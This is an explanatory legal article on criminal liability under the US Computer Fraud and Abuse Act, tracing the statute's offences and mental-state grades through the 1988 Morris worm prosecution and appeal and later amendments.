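# The Morris Worm and Lori Drew Cases: Criminal Liability for Software Misuse under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

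## What does the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make a crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, is the main United States federal law against breaking into computers and damaging them. Prosecutors can use it to send people to prison, and victims can use it to sue. Two early prosecutions tested how far it reaches. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that copied itself from machine to machine much faster than he had meant, and a jury convicted him. Lori Drew took part in running a false profile on the social network MySpace, against the site's rules. A jury convicted her in 2008, but the trial judge threw out the verdict the next year. Discussions of both cases often confuse three questions that the statute and the courts treated separately: who performed the forbidden act, what that person's state of mind was, and when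 one person is responsible for another's crime.

### From 1984 to 1986

In the early 1980s, prosecutors had to charge computer intruders under the mail and wire fraud statutes, which covered some cases but not others. *Cybercrime and the Law*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Berris, 2023), notes that the House report on the first computer-crime bill also mentioned the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager nearly starts a world war after mistaking the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal for a game. The resulting 1984 law was short and covered people who obtained national security secrets, obtained bank or credit records, or trespassed in government computers. The Department of Justice complained that the law made prosecutions difficult.

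Congress rewrote the law in 1986, giving it its present name and adding offences of computer fraud, damaging other people's data and trafficking in passwords. According to the Department of Justice's *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2015), a manual for federal prosecutors, Congress wanted to leave ordinary computer crime to the states. It therefore confined the federal law to computers of the government and certain financial institutions, and to crimes that crossed state lines. The statute now reaches much further. It covers any "protected computer", which includes every computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and courts take that to mean anything connected to the internet. Congress last amended the section in October 2020, to cover voting systems.

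### The offences and their penalties

Lawyers refer to each offence by its paragraph number. The table leaves out three offences that play little part in the two cases: obtaining national security information (a)(1), trespassing in government computers (a)(3) and extortion (a)(7). The penalties shown are the longest prison terms the current code allows for a first offence. A judge may impose a shorter term, or a fine instead.

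| Paragraph | Act | Mental state | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) Obtaining information | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and so obtaining information from a protected computer, a federal agency or certain financial records | Intent as to the access | 1 year; 5 years if the motive is commercial or financial gain, if the act furthers another crime or a tort (a civil wrong), or if the information is worth more than $5,000 |
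| (a)(4) Fraud | Accessing a protected computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and so furthering a fraud and obtaining something of value | Knowledge, and intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) Damage by transmission | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command that damages a protected computer | Knowledge as to the transmission; intent as to the damage | 1 year; 10 years if a listed harm follows; more for serious injury or death |
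| (a)(5)(B) Reckless damage | Accessing a protected computer without authorization and so damaging a computer | Intent as to the access; recklessness as to the damage | 1 year; 5 years if a listed harm follows |
| (a)(5)(C) Damage and loss | Accessing a protected computer without authorization and so causing damage and loss | Intent as to the access; none stated as to the damage and loss | 1 year |
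| (a)(6) Password trafficking | Trafficking in a password or similar means of unauthorized access, where this affects interstate commerce or the computer serves the government | Knowledge, and intent to defraud | 1 year |
| (b) Attempt and conspiracy | Trying, or agreeing with others, to commit any offence in (a) | Intent to commit the offence | Attempt: as for the completed offence. Conspiracy: no clear maximum |

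The statute does not define "authorization", although much depends on the word. A person acts "without authorization" by having no permission to enter the computer at all. A person "exceeds authorized access" by entering with permission and then obtaining or altering information that he or she is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Supreme Court has since read "exceeds authorized access" narrowly, to cover only information in parts of the computer that are off limits to that person. The other elements of (a)(2) exclude little conduct. Reading something on a screen counts as obtaining information, and the judge in Lori Drew's case observed that anyone who contacts a website has obtained information from a protected computer. Liability therefore depends mainly on whether the visitor had permission, which explains why courts have disagreed about that point for so long.

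"Damage" means any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The Department of Justice gives the examples of a pupil who breaks into a rival school's website and covers it with graffiti, and an attacker who floods a newspaper's site so that it will not load for 45 minutes. The second example counts as damage because readers could not reach the site, even though no files were lost. Some civil courts have also counted merely copying confidential files as damage. The Department advises prosecutors to be cautious with that theory, which no criminal case had adopted when it gave this advice.

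The "listed harms" in the table turn a misdemeanor (a crime punishable by at most one year in prison) into a felony. They are losses of at least $5,000 in a year, actual or potential interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to a government computer used for justice, defence or national security, and damage to ten or more protected computers in a year. Loss includes the wages of staff who investigate and repair the damage, and sales the victim missed while its system was down. Prosecutors may add up the losses of many victims of one course of conduct, so a worm that costs 5,000 owners one dollar each reaches the threshold. Releasing self-spreading software can therefore very easily be a felony, provided the defendant had the required mental state.

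### The ladder of mental states

Most crimes require a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act, and the law ranks guilty minds by how bad they are. Suppose a student guesses the administrator's password to a town library's catalogue server, logs in one night and runs a program that copies the records. The server crashes, and the staff spend $6,000 worth of working time restoring it. The student meant to log in and knew he had no permission. The cases below differ only in his attitude to the crash.

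Someone who knowingly transmits a program and intentionally damages a library's computers with it, perhaps to get back at the library over a fine, commits the offence in (a)(5)(A). If the loss exceeds $5,000, he faces up to ten years in prison.

The student may instead have wanted only the records, while being almost certain that the copying would bring the server down. He would then have acted knowingly. The Senate committee behind the 1986 act described a person who acts knowingly as one aware that the result is "practically certain to follow from his conduct", whatever he wants. Knowledge may not be enough for (a)(5)(A), however. In the civil case *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit took intentional damage to require a "conscious purpose" of causing it. On that reading the student falls outside (a)(5)(A), though a jury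 might well infer the purpose from his near certainty. He would still be guilty under (a)(5)(B), because someone who is sure of a harm and goes ahead has disregarded the risk of it.

Suppose next that he had read a warning that the program sometimes crashes old servers, and had run it anyway. He would have been reckless, because he knew of a serious and unjustified risk and took it. His offence would fall under paragraph (a)(5)(B), which carries a maximum sentence of five years. If he had not bothered to read the warning, he would have been only negligent, because he failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. His offence would then be the misdemeanor in (a)(5)(C).

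The least culpable case is the student who had checked everything but was unlucky, because the server had a hidden fault that any extra load would have triggered. The Department of Justice calls (a)(5)(C) the offence of causing damage negligently, but the word "negligently" does not appear in it. The paragraph punishes a person who intentionally enters without authorization and "causes damage and loss". Read literally, it makes the intruder criminally liable even for damage caused by pure bad luck. Courts may soften this through the requirement of causation. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), decided under an earlier version of the statute, the appeals court approved a jury instruction that losses had to be the natural and foreseeable result of the damage.

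So the same crash can bring ten years, five years or one year in prison. In every version the student entered on purpose, as (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) require, so neither paragraph covers a person who reaches someone else's server through a mistyped address. They also exclude people who have permission to use the computer. A librarian who carelessly crashes the catalogue while at work commits no offence under the CFAA, but crashing it on purpose is an offence under (a)(5)(A), which does not require unauthorized access. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a charging policy updated in May 2022, also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Defendants cannot enforce that policy in court, so it protects them only as long as the Department follows it.

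### Doing the act and helping with it

The person who commits a crime is its principal, and a principal does not have to touch the victim's computer. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2002), an employee hid malicious code in software he wrote for his employer's network. The code lay dormant for four months, then disabled several hundred handheld computers. The appeals court held that he had knowingly caused the code's transmission, even though the program was running without him by then.

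Suppose a friend supplies the student's copying program and does nothing else. The friend has accessed no computer and transmitted nothing to the library, and section 1030 contains no offence of helping. However, a general federal statute, section 2 of Title 18, punishes anyone who aids and abets a federal crime as if he or she had committed it. The friend is guilty under that statute only if the student committed the offence and the friend meant it to succeed. Prosecutors often combine aiding and abetting with conspiracy when they charge people who write and sell malicious software.

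Two parts of section 1030 cover people who do not themselves break into a computer. A friend who sells the student the library's password, with intent to defraud, commits the separate crime of password trafficking, whether or not the student ever logs in. Paragraph (b) covers people who try and fail to commit a crime under the section, and people who agree to commit one together. The government need not prove that the conspirators took any step beyond agreeing. They can be guilty even if the plan could not have succeeded, a principle one appeals court has upheld for a conspiracy whose target was a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract intruders. Congress added conspiracy to (b) in 2008 but failed to set clear penalties for it, so the Department of Justice steers its prosecutors towards the general conspiracy statute.

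### Prosecutions and private lawsuits

Prosecutors decide whether to bring a criminal case, and they must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to prison. Prosecutors' priorities can change without any change to the statute. According to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to clients (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), President Trump ordered the Attorney General in June 2026 to give priority to section 1030 cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Such an order affects who gets charged, but it cannot create new crimes.

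Paragraph (g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to bring a civil suit against the violator for compensation or an injunction, which is a court order to stop. The plaintiff has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, but it must still prove a violation, including the required mental state, and one of the first five listed harms. Damage to ten computers is not one of those five, although Berris's primer includes it. The library, with its $6,000 loss, could sue the student within two years and recover its economic losses. If the repairs had cost $400, the library could not have sued on that ground, but a prosecutor could still have charged the student with a misdemeanor.

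The last sentence of (g) bars suits under the CFAA for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added it after a Texas court held in 1999 that Toshiba had transmitted code within the meaning of the damage offence by shipping computers with faulty software that deleted data from floppy disks. The sentence applies only to civil suits, but a merely careless manufacturer would also be hard to prosecute under (a)(5), because it did not intend the damage and has not usually broken into a computer.

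Civil suits have shaped the criminal law because most published decisions on section 1030 come from them, and courts must give the statute's words the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. A civil ruling that a rival company's employee acted "without authorization" therefore also helps define the crime.

### How courts settle what the words mean

The rule of lenity requires a court to choose the reading of a criminal statute that favors the defendant if the statute remains truly ambiguous after the court has used the ordinary tools of interpretation. The rule rests on the principle that Congress should define crimes, and that nobody should go to prison on a guess about what Congress meant. The Ninth Circuit relied on it in *United States v. Nosal* (2012), when it refused to treat a breach of an employer's restrictions on computer use as a federal crime. Because the statute's words mean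 the same thing in civil cases, a defendant in a commercial dispute can benefit from the rule too. Lenity only narrows a statute, whereas the vagueness doctrine, on which Lori Drew's judge relied, bars a conviction outright where the law gave no fair warning.

The weight of such a ruling depends on which court made it. Federal trials take place in district courts. Appeals go to one of the regional courts of appeals, called circuits, and then to the Supreme Court if it agrees to hear the case. A published decision of a court of appeals binds every district court in its circuit and later panels of the same court. Courts elsewhere may find its reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. Circuits can therefore disagree, as they did over the meaning of "exceeds authorized access". Until the Supreme Court ruled on the phrase in 2021, an employee who looked up records for private reasons risked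 prosecution in Florida for something that was not a federal crime in California.

A binding decision controls later cases only on the points the court had to decide. Its other remarks are dicta, which later courts may ignore. The Seventh Circuit's opinion in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006) became the leading authority for the view that a disloyal employee loses authorization to use a work computer. The Department of Justice has pointed out that the opinion's discussion of authorization may be dicta, since the offence at issue did not require proof of unauthorized access.

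*United States v. Morris* (1991) is a Second Circuit ruling that binds the courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, though it interprets wording that Congress has since amended. *United States v. Drew* (2009) is the decision of one trial judge in Los Angeles. It does not bind other judges, even in the same court, but they may follow it if they find it convincing. The Department of Justice's manual quotes the *Drew* opinion, which went in Drew's favor, as authority that the government can easily prove that a visitor to a website obtained information from a protected computer.

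## What did the Morris worm do, and how was its author convicted?

In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. He had learned much about networks as an undergraduate at Harvard and in various jobs, and he liked to discuss with other students how he might get past network security. In October he began writing a worm to do this. A worm is a program that can copy itself from one computer to another and run there without anyone's help, whereas a virus, strictly defined, has to attach itself to another program. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, research laboratories, companies and government sites.

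On appeal, the Second Circuit in *United States v. Morris* (1991) described Morris's goal as demonstrating how inadequate the networks' security was. A Cornell commission was less persuaded. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989), published in the university's newspaper, reports that the commission called any gain in public awareness an "accidental by-product" and thought Morris might have had no explicit purpose at all. The commission was guessing, since Morris declined an interview on his lawyer's advice. Still, its doubts have some force, because Morris took great trouble to keep the worm from being noticed, and a hidden worm would demonstrate little unless he meant to announce it later.

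### The release and the four ways in

Morris seems to have tested parts of the worm for two weeks. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) were members of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team that took the program apart. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, their account of the outbreak, they report that a government analyst found trials of one break-in method in Cornell's mail logs, starting on 19 October.

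Morris released the finished program on Wednesday 2 November. The court found that he did so from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. According to an FBI history page preserved by the public-records site MuckRock, he hacked into the MIT machine from his terminal in Ithaca. The time of release is less certain. The Cornell logs show the worm running there at 5:02 p.m. and infecting a second machine two minutes later, which may have been the launch or one last test. Cornell's commission put the release shortly after 7:26 p.m.

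The worm had four ways of getting into a computer. One was through sendmail, a program that delivered mail on many machines running the Unix operating system. Sendmail had a testing feature that let a distant user send commands in place of an address, and many suppliers shipped it switched on. Another was through the finger service, which gave callers information about a machine's users. The worm sent the service more text than it had room for, and the overflow made the machine run the worm's instructions. The third needed no programming flaw, because many computers kept lists of "trusted" machines whose users could log in without a password. The worm used this access to move between them.

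The last method was guessing passwords. The worm tried each user's name, the name doubled and the name reversed, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the infected machine's spelling dictionary. Earlier research had found that simple variations on the account name could reveal up to 30% of passwords where users chose carelessly.

Once inside a computer, the worm took the name of an ordinary system program, deleted its own files from the disk and regularly replaced itself with a fresh process so that none used a suspicious amount of computing time. It could run only on two kinds of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3, so it missed some places entirely. Spafford (1988), a computer scientist at Purdue University, concluded in *The Internet Worm Program* that the worm's author had deliberately designed it to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop. Spafford nonetheless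 judged it "benign in intent", because it altered no files and sent no information back.

By 9 p.m. the worm had reached Stanford and the RAND Corporation, and by 11 p.m. the University of Maryland and Berkeley. Administrators noticed the load as copies of the worm piled up on their machines, which slowed severely or crashed. At MIT's Media Lab, staff killed what they thought was a runaway local program and went out to dinner. They realized only afterward that something was arriving by email.

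### One copy in seven

Morris had foreseen that several copies on one machine would slow it down, perhaps crash it, and reveal the worm. According to the court, the worm therefore checked whether each computer already held a copy, and left the machine alone if it did. An administrator could have defeated this check by making an uninfected machine falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. He also counted on shutdowns, which killed the worm and typically happened every week or two.

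Under this rule, a machine that receives *q* queries a day from other copies and restarts every *d* days will collect *q* × *d* / 7 extra copies before the restart clears them.

| Queries a day | Extra copies a day | Extra copies after one week | Extra copies after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 | 10 | 70 | 140 |
| 700 | 100 | 700 | 1,400 |

The rule does no harm if a machine is queried once a day, but at 70 queries a day the machine is running 70 copies of the worm by the end of the week, each guessing passwords and attacking other computers. The court found that Morris had underestimated the number of queries, and that weekly restarts would have kept the number of copies down if his estimate had been right.

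The number of queries would also have grown, because every extra copy looked for victims of its own. Eichin and Rochlis observed that a machine with several infections spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to their number. Suppose that each copy sends ten queries a day to machines that already have the worm, and that all the machines fill up at the same rate. If only one copy per machine sent queries, the rule would add ten copies to each machine in a week. Because the new copies send queries too, the number multiplies by about 4.2 every day and reaches some 22,000 copies per machine after a week. A designer who overlooked the new copies' queries would therefore have underestimated the week's total by a factor of about two thousand, although no real computer of the time would have kept running long enough to reach it.

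Spafford, and Eichin and Rochlis, worked from the code and describe the mechanism differently from the judges. The worm looked for another copy on a machine only after it had copied itself in and made its first attempts on other computers. Each new copy had a random one-in-seven chance of skipping this check, rather than the worm counting to seven. Spafford called a copy that skipped it "immortal", since it never again took part in reducing the number of copies. Otherwise, the new copy and the resident copy exchanged random numbers to decide which should quit, so the older one quit about half the time.

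The copy that was supposed to quit did not do so at once, either. It first had to finish gathering its lists of targets and users, try the obvious passwords and work through at least ten words of its dictionary. Almost any error during the check also made a copy immortal. If several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, most could not complete the check and stayed. If the machine was slow, the exchange timed out and the new copy stayed. Extra copies slowed the machine, so it kept more of the new ones.

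On average, one arriving copy in seven still became immortal by design, so the real numbers must have been higher than those in the table. The judges attributed the failure to one bad guess about a rate. According to the programmers, Morris also botched the part of the program that was supposed to limit the number of copies, and a more cautious ratio than one in seven would not have fixed that.

The same part of the code is the best evidence of Morris's state of mind. Spafford reasoned that an author who didn't care about the worm's growth would not have built in limits, so he blamed a lack of understanding. He also noticed that each copy shuffled its list of targets, so several copies on one machine would tend to divide the work. This suggests that Morris expected some duplication and was not much worried by it. He knew what accumulated copies would do to a machine, chose a rule that let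 some accumulate, and misjudged how many. That looks more like recklessness than carelessness. It would be much harder to show that he wanted the crashes, since they exposed the worm.

### The warning that came too late

Morris soon discovered that the worm was spreading much faster than he had planned, and he contacted friends at Harvard. One of them, Andrew Sudduth, posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network specialists at 3:34 on Thursday morning. It warned that a virus might be loose on the internet, passed on an apology as "the gist of a message I got" (quoted in Seeley, 1988, *A Tour of the Worm*), and listed three steps that would stop the worm from spreading, including repairing the finger service. As far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, nobody else had yet found the hole in finger. Berkeley's programmers published their first fixes two and a half hours later, but these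 dealt with sendmail. A full explanation of the finger attack did not go out until Thursday evening, so Sudduth's message could have saved people most of a day.

Hardly anyone saw the message in time. The court blamed a clogged network. Eichin and Rochlis traced the delay to a relay computer that was out of service for most of the crisis, when many sites were cutting off their mail because the worm was arriving by that route. The time stamps they print show that the relay received the message at 3:47 on Thursday morning and that the machine running the mailing list got it late on Friday night, nearly 47 hours later, although they put the delay there at 20 hours. The message reached their own part of MIT just before six on Saturday morning. Most sites had already got rid of the worm by Friday evening, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, then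 called the General Accounting Office (GAO).

Cornell's commission found that Morris made only "minimal efforts" to stop the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility about it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*. Sudduth described him as surprised and alarmed, and both accounts can be true. But the teams at MIT and Berkeley were exchanging findings by telephone for much of Thursday and Friday, and a call from Morris, the one person who knew exactly how the worm worked, would have helped them more than the unsigned message on a failing mail system.

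### How much harm did it do?

The worm destroyed no data, but users lost computing time and staff spent hours getting machines running again. The court put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per installation. The installations included universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Two government laboratories reported higher costs to GAO: $72,500 at NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, mostly in staff time.

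Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected, because no organization was responsible for counting them. Eichin and Rochlis trace the usual figure of 6,000 to the Thursday evening, when two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT had the worm. The 10% was "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some then announced that the worm had hit "at least" 6,000 machines. Even if the guess was right for MIT, there was no reason to think that other places had the same share of VAX and Sun-3 computers. Ohio State, for instance, had no computers of a type the worm was known to infect.

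A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet estimated instead that the worm had infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and caused losses of between $100,000 and $10 million. His survey is better evidence than a guess made for television, but the low ends of both ranges look doubtful. The two government laboratories together reported $172,500 in losses, so his minimum for losses is too low unless they exaggerated. A Stanford administrator wrote that week that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on a campus with about 2,500 of them. If he was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,000 infections.

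Some in the computer industry claimed damage of about $96 million. The Cornell commission disputed this, pointing out that no work or data had been irretrievably lost. The claim is also implausible because the worm damaged no files on the computers it infected. Repairs would have had to cost $16,000 per machine if there were 6,000 of them, or $32,000 if there were 3,000, as the Harvard researcher estimated.

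These uncertainties could not help Morris much at trial, because prosecutors charged him with an offence that required total losses of only $1,000 within a year. Livermore's bill alone was a hundred times that, and five sites with losses at the bottom of the court's range would have met the threshold.

### The felony charge

FBI agents quickly identified Morris, and a federal grand jury in Syracuse took up the case. Investigators seized his files from a Harvard laboratory, and the grand jury summoned two people who worked there. Meanwhile, a Cornell commission of professors and administrators ran its own inquiry. It relied on his computer account, telephone records and published analyses of the worm, and concluded that he had acted alone. Cornell released the report in April 1989, after holding it back for six weeks at the request of both the prosecutors and the defence.

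The commission called the release "a juvenile act" that showed "reckless disregard" of its probable consequences. According to press accounts, the report found that the worm was neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal, and that Morris clearly should have known it would replicate uncontrollably. The last finding differs legally from "reckless disregard", since "should have known" describes negligence. Universities and software companies disagreed about whether it was wise to report security flaws, and the commission found it "hard to fault him" for keeping quiet about those he had discovered.

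Prosecutors had no statute written with worms in mind. In June 1989, GAO described the 1986 Act as "untried" for incidents of this kind, noted that it left important terms undefined, and warned that highly technical evidence might hinder a prosecution. Wire fraud was a possible alternative. The two obvious charges under the Act were trespass in government computers, a misdemeanor for a first offender, and (a)(5)(A) as it then stood, a felony with a maximum sentence of five years. The felony provision applied to anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorization and, by doing so, damaged information or prevented authorized use, causing losses of $1,000 or more.

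The government chose the felony, and a grand jury indicted Morris in 1989. The felony fit better because the only harm was jammed computers, many of which belonged to universities. A charge of trespassing on government computers would not have covered those. But the felony was a risk for the prosecutors, because the House committee had described the offence as one of "malicious damage" when Congress created it, and Morris had intended the worm to leave its hosts working normally. The prosecutors argued that the word "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the access. If they were right, Morris could be guilty without intending any damage.

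### The trial and the sentence

The case went to trial in Syracuse before Judge Howard Munson, who agreed with the prosecutors about the word. Morris's main remaining defense was authorization. He had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone with such an account could send mail to other machines on the network and look up their users. His lawyers argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, which the felony did not cover. Munson refused to acquit him on that ground. He reasoned that even if putting the worm onto its first computer merely exceeded Morris's authority, Morris had designed it to spread to computers where he had no account, partly by guessing other people's passwords. The jury found Morris guilty early in 1990. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction the following year, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

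In May 1990 Munson sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and ordered him to pay the costs of his supervision. The fine was less than a fifth of the largest loss the appeals court mentioned. Spafford (1994), in a message to the security mailing list Bugtraq, described the sentence as "outside of Federal sentencing guidelines". Those guidelines, which covered crimes committed from November 1987, set a range of months in prison for each offence and offender, and judges had to justify going outside it. Munson must have gone below the range, because Morris received no prison time. The sentence was close to what the Cornell commission thought computer scientists generally wanted, which was to discipline Morris without ruining his career.

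Morris was very probably the first person convicted under the 1986 Act for releasing a self-spreading program, since nobody had used the Act against one by June 1989. The FBI's page calls him the first person convicted under the Act at all, and many accounts repeat this, but it appears to be wrong. In early 1989, about a year before Morris's trial, a federal court in Chicago convicted Herbert Zinn, a teenager who had broken into AT&T computers, under the same Act.

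Morris later earned a doctorate at Harvard. According to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*, he became a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator and a tenured professor at MIT, the university from which he had released the worm.

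## What did the appeals court decide in Morris, and would he be convicted today?

On appeal, Morris's lawyers did not dispute that he had written and released the worm, but argued that the 1986 Act did not make what he had done a felony. Three judges of the Second Circuit ruled against him on 7 March 1991. They held that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended the harm, and that a man with legitimate accounts on the network could still count as an intruder on it.

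The 1986 version of the offence applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so "alters, damages, or destroys information" in it or "prevents authorized use", causing losses of at least $1,000 in a year. "Federal interest computer" covered machines used by the government or a financial institution, and also machines in any offence that involved computers in more than one state. Morris's worm spread across a national network and reached many computers of both kinds.

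### Did he have to intend the harm?

The word "intentionally" appears once in that sentence, before "accesses". Morris argued that it also applied to the damage, while the prosecutors argued that it applied only up to the comma after "authorization". Morris had plainly meant the worm to enter other people's machines but had probably not meant to crash them, so his conviction depended on whether "intentionally" applied to the damage.

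The prosecutors first argued that the statute's comma separated the access from the damage so clearly that the judges had no reason to consult the congressional committee reports on the bill. The trial judge had also thought the text clear, though the appeals court was less sure. Courts had sometimes treated a phrase set off by commas as independent, but they had also applied a word like "knowingly" to what followed the punctuation, as the Supreme Court did in 1985 with a law on the misuse of food stamps. The judges therefore turned to the history of the statute.

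Morris's strongest support came from the legislative history. The Senate committee had described the new offence as "designed to penalize those who intentionally alter, damage, or destroy certain computerized data". The House committee had called it a "malicious damage" felony, a label that suggests the damage must be intended, and wrote that it had included an "intentional" standard "for this felony". A member of the committee used the same label in the floor debate.

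The prosecutors answered by pointing to the 1984 version of the law, which punished anyone who "knowingly accesses a computer without authorization" and by that conduct "knowingly uses, modifies, destroys, or discloses information" in it. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to the stricter "intentionally" and used it only once. The Senate committee had feared that "knowingly" might cover a person who had "stumble[d] into" someone else's file, and it wanted to spare people whose access was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". That concern was about how people got into a computer, so the prosecutors' reading fully addressed it.

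They also pointed to other offences in the section, such as obtaining national security secrets, where Congress had named one mental state for the access and another for what followed. Morris replied that Congress had to mention both in those offences because they were different, whereas a single mental state needed only one mention. The court found this plausible but rejected it because Congress had used the same word twice in the 1984 text. It held that "intentionally" applied only to the access and described the committee remarks that supported Morris as "isolated language".

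The argument from the missing adverb is good, but less decisive than the court suggested. Congress rewrote the whole paragraph in 1986, and a drafter shortening a long sentence may drop a repeated word without meaning to change who could be convicted. The court should also have responded more fully to the House committee's remark, which applied the "intentional" standard to the felony as a whole. Ten years later the Senate Judiciary Committee, in *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996), recalled that in 1986 people had expected the paragraph to cover lost computer time that "resulted from intentional damage to the computer". That supports Morris's reading, although courts give little weight to a later committee's account of what an earlier Congress intended.

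The judges did not mention the rule of lenity. It might not have helped Morris anyway, since they thought the 1984 text had removed the doubt about the statute's meaning.

### Was he an intruder?

The 1986 felony applied only to access "without authorization". Congress had left out people who had permission to use a computer but went beyond it, so Morris could still win if he had only exceeded his permission. The Senate committee had written that the offence would be "aimed at 'outsiders'", meaning people without permission to use any federal interest computer. Morris had permission to use several through his university accounts.

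The court found a different passage in the same Senate report, in which the committee said that the neighbouring offence of trespass in government computers would apply when an employee of one department broke into another's computers. The committee gave the example of a Labor Department worker who uses the department's computers to get into the FBI's. The judges therefore considered permission one computer at a time. They added that Congress surely did not mean to protect a person with a State Department account who damages Defense Department computers.

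The court then looked at how the worm had used the mail program and the finger service, both of which Morris was entitled to use. It found that he had not used them "in any way related to their intended function". He had sent no mail and looked up no users, and had instead found holes that gave him a "special and unauthorized access route into other computers". Lawyers call this reasoning the intended-function test. Anyone on the network could ask the finger service about a user, because that was its purpose. The worm sent it more text than it could handle, which made the machine run the worm's instructions, and no administrator had offered that use. Under this test, permission to use a service does not cover everything a person can make it do.

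However, the court's reasoning depends on what a feature is for. That is easy to decide for finger, which nobody wrote to run a stranger's instructions, but harder for sendmail. The court called the worm's way into sendmail a bug, but the testing feature it used worked as its programmers had designed it. A better reason for the same result is that the administrators had never offered that feature to the public, and many probably didn't know it was running. The judges admitted that another case might fall into a "nebulous area" between entering without permission and going beyond the permission given.

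An older edition of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors notes that the First Circuit criticized a similar test as too vague in a 2003 civil case about a program that copied data from a website. The First Circuit preferred to ask what the site's owner had expressly forbidden. The manual also describes Morris as an insider who strayed so far beyond his permission that the court in his case treated him as having none. The Morris opinion supports a narrower account, in which he never had permission to use the machines he broke into. On the Department's account, a person can lose permission by misusing it, whereas on the narrower account a court only has to ask whether he had permission to use that machine in the first place.

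The worm also guessed passwords and moved between machines that trusted each other, so the verdict did not depend on its use of sendmail and finger. The intended-function test adds little here, because a login program works as intended when it admits someone who types the right password. But a person who guesses a stranger's password has no account of his own on the machine. The trial judge had also relied on this lack of an account, and it would support the conviction even if the intended-function test were wrong.

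Morris then weakened his own case by arguing that his conduct belonged under paragraph (a)(3), trespass in government computers, which was only a misdemeanor. That paragraph also required access "without authorization" and did not cover people who merely went beyond their permission. By accepting that he had violated it, he accepted that he had entered NASA and military computers without permission. He then argued that the felony covered only people with no access to any federal interest computer. The judges replied that Congress can aim a law at one group without limiting it to that group.

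The last dispute was over the jury instructions. The appeals court upheld Judge Munson's decision not to define "authorization" for the jurors, because the word was "of common usage, without any technical or ambiguous meaning". It also upheld his decision not to explain "exceeding authorized access", because the explanation might have led jurors to think they had to acquit Morris if any of his conduct fitted that description, even though the rest was enough to convict him.

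The opinion's remark that "authorization" is a word of common usage has held up worse than the rest of it. Ten years later the First Circuit called the meaning of "without authorization" elusive, and courts have argued about it ever since. The lack of a definition probably did Morris no harm, since jurors hardly need one to decide whether he had permission to guess other people's passwords, but a defendant in a closer case would badly need one.

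### From one felony to three grades

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sablan* (1996) concerned Bernadette Sablan, who had recently been fired from a Guam branch of the Bank of Hawaii for getting around its security procedures. Early one morning in August 1992, she left a bar, entered the closed bank through an unlocked loading dock, used a key she had kept to reach her old workplace, and logged into the mainframe with an old password. She said she had only opened some files and logged off, while prosecutors said she had changed some and deleted others. On either account, she severely damaged the files. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal on whether the government had to prove that she intended the damage.

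The Ninth Circuit judges were franker about the text than the Second Circuit had been, calling it ambiguous and accepting that both readings were proper English. They still adopted the reasoning in *Morris* and upheld the conviction. Damage that the defendant may not have intended helped make her a felon and also raised her sentence, because the size of the loss lengthened the range she faced. The bank's bill came to about $28,000, including $5,350 for a meeting with the FBI, a staff meeting and the handling of crank calls. The court excluded those three items from what she had to repay, but the rest was still enough for the longer range.

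By the time of that decision, Congress had replaced the wording. The 1994 text, reprinted in *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill*, no longer required a break-in for the damage offence. It made knowingly transmitting a program or command a felony if the sender intended it to do damage, and a misdemeanor if the sender recklessly disregarded a serious risk that it would. The 1986 felony had not covered insiders, so the Justice Department had turned down some cases in which people deliberately planted malicious code on computers they had permission to use.

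Under the new wording, a hacker who broke in and carelessly wrecked a system no longer committed any offence under the paragraph, but an employee who copied a file from a floppy disk without checking it for viruses might have counted as reckless. Congress amended the paragraph again in 1996, creating the three grades that remain in force. Intentional damage is a crime for anybody, while reckless or accidental damage is a crime only for people who break in. The Senate Judiciary Committee defended the difference by arguing that for intruders "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal", and that any other rule would "openly invite hackers to break into computer systems".

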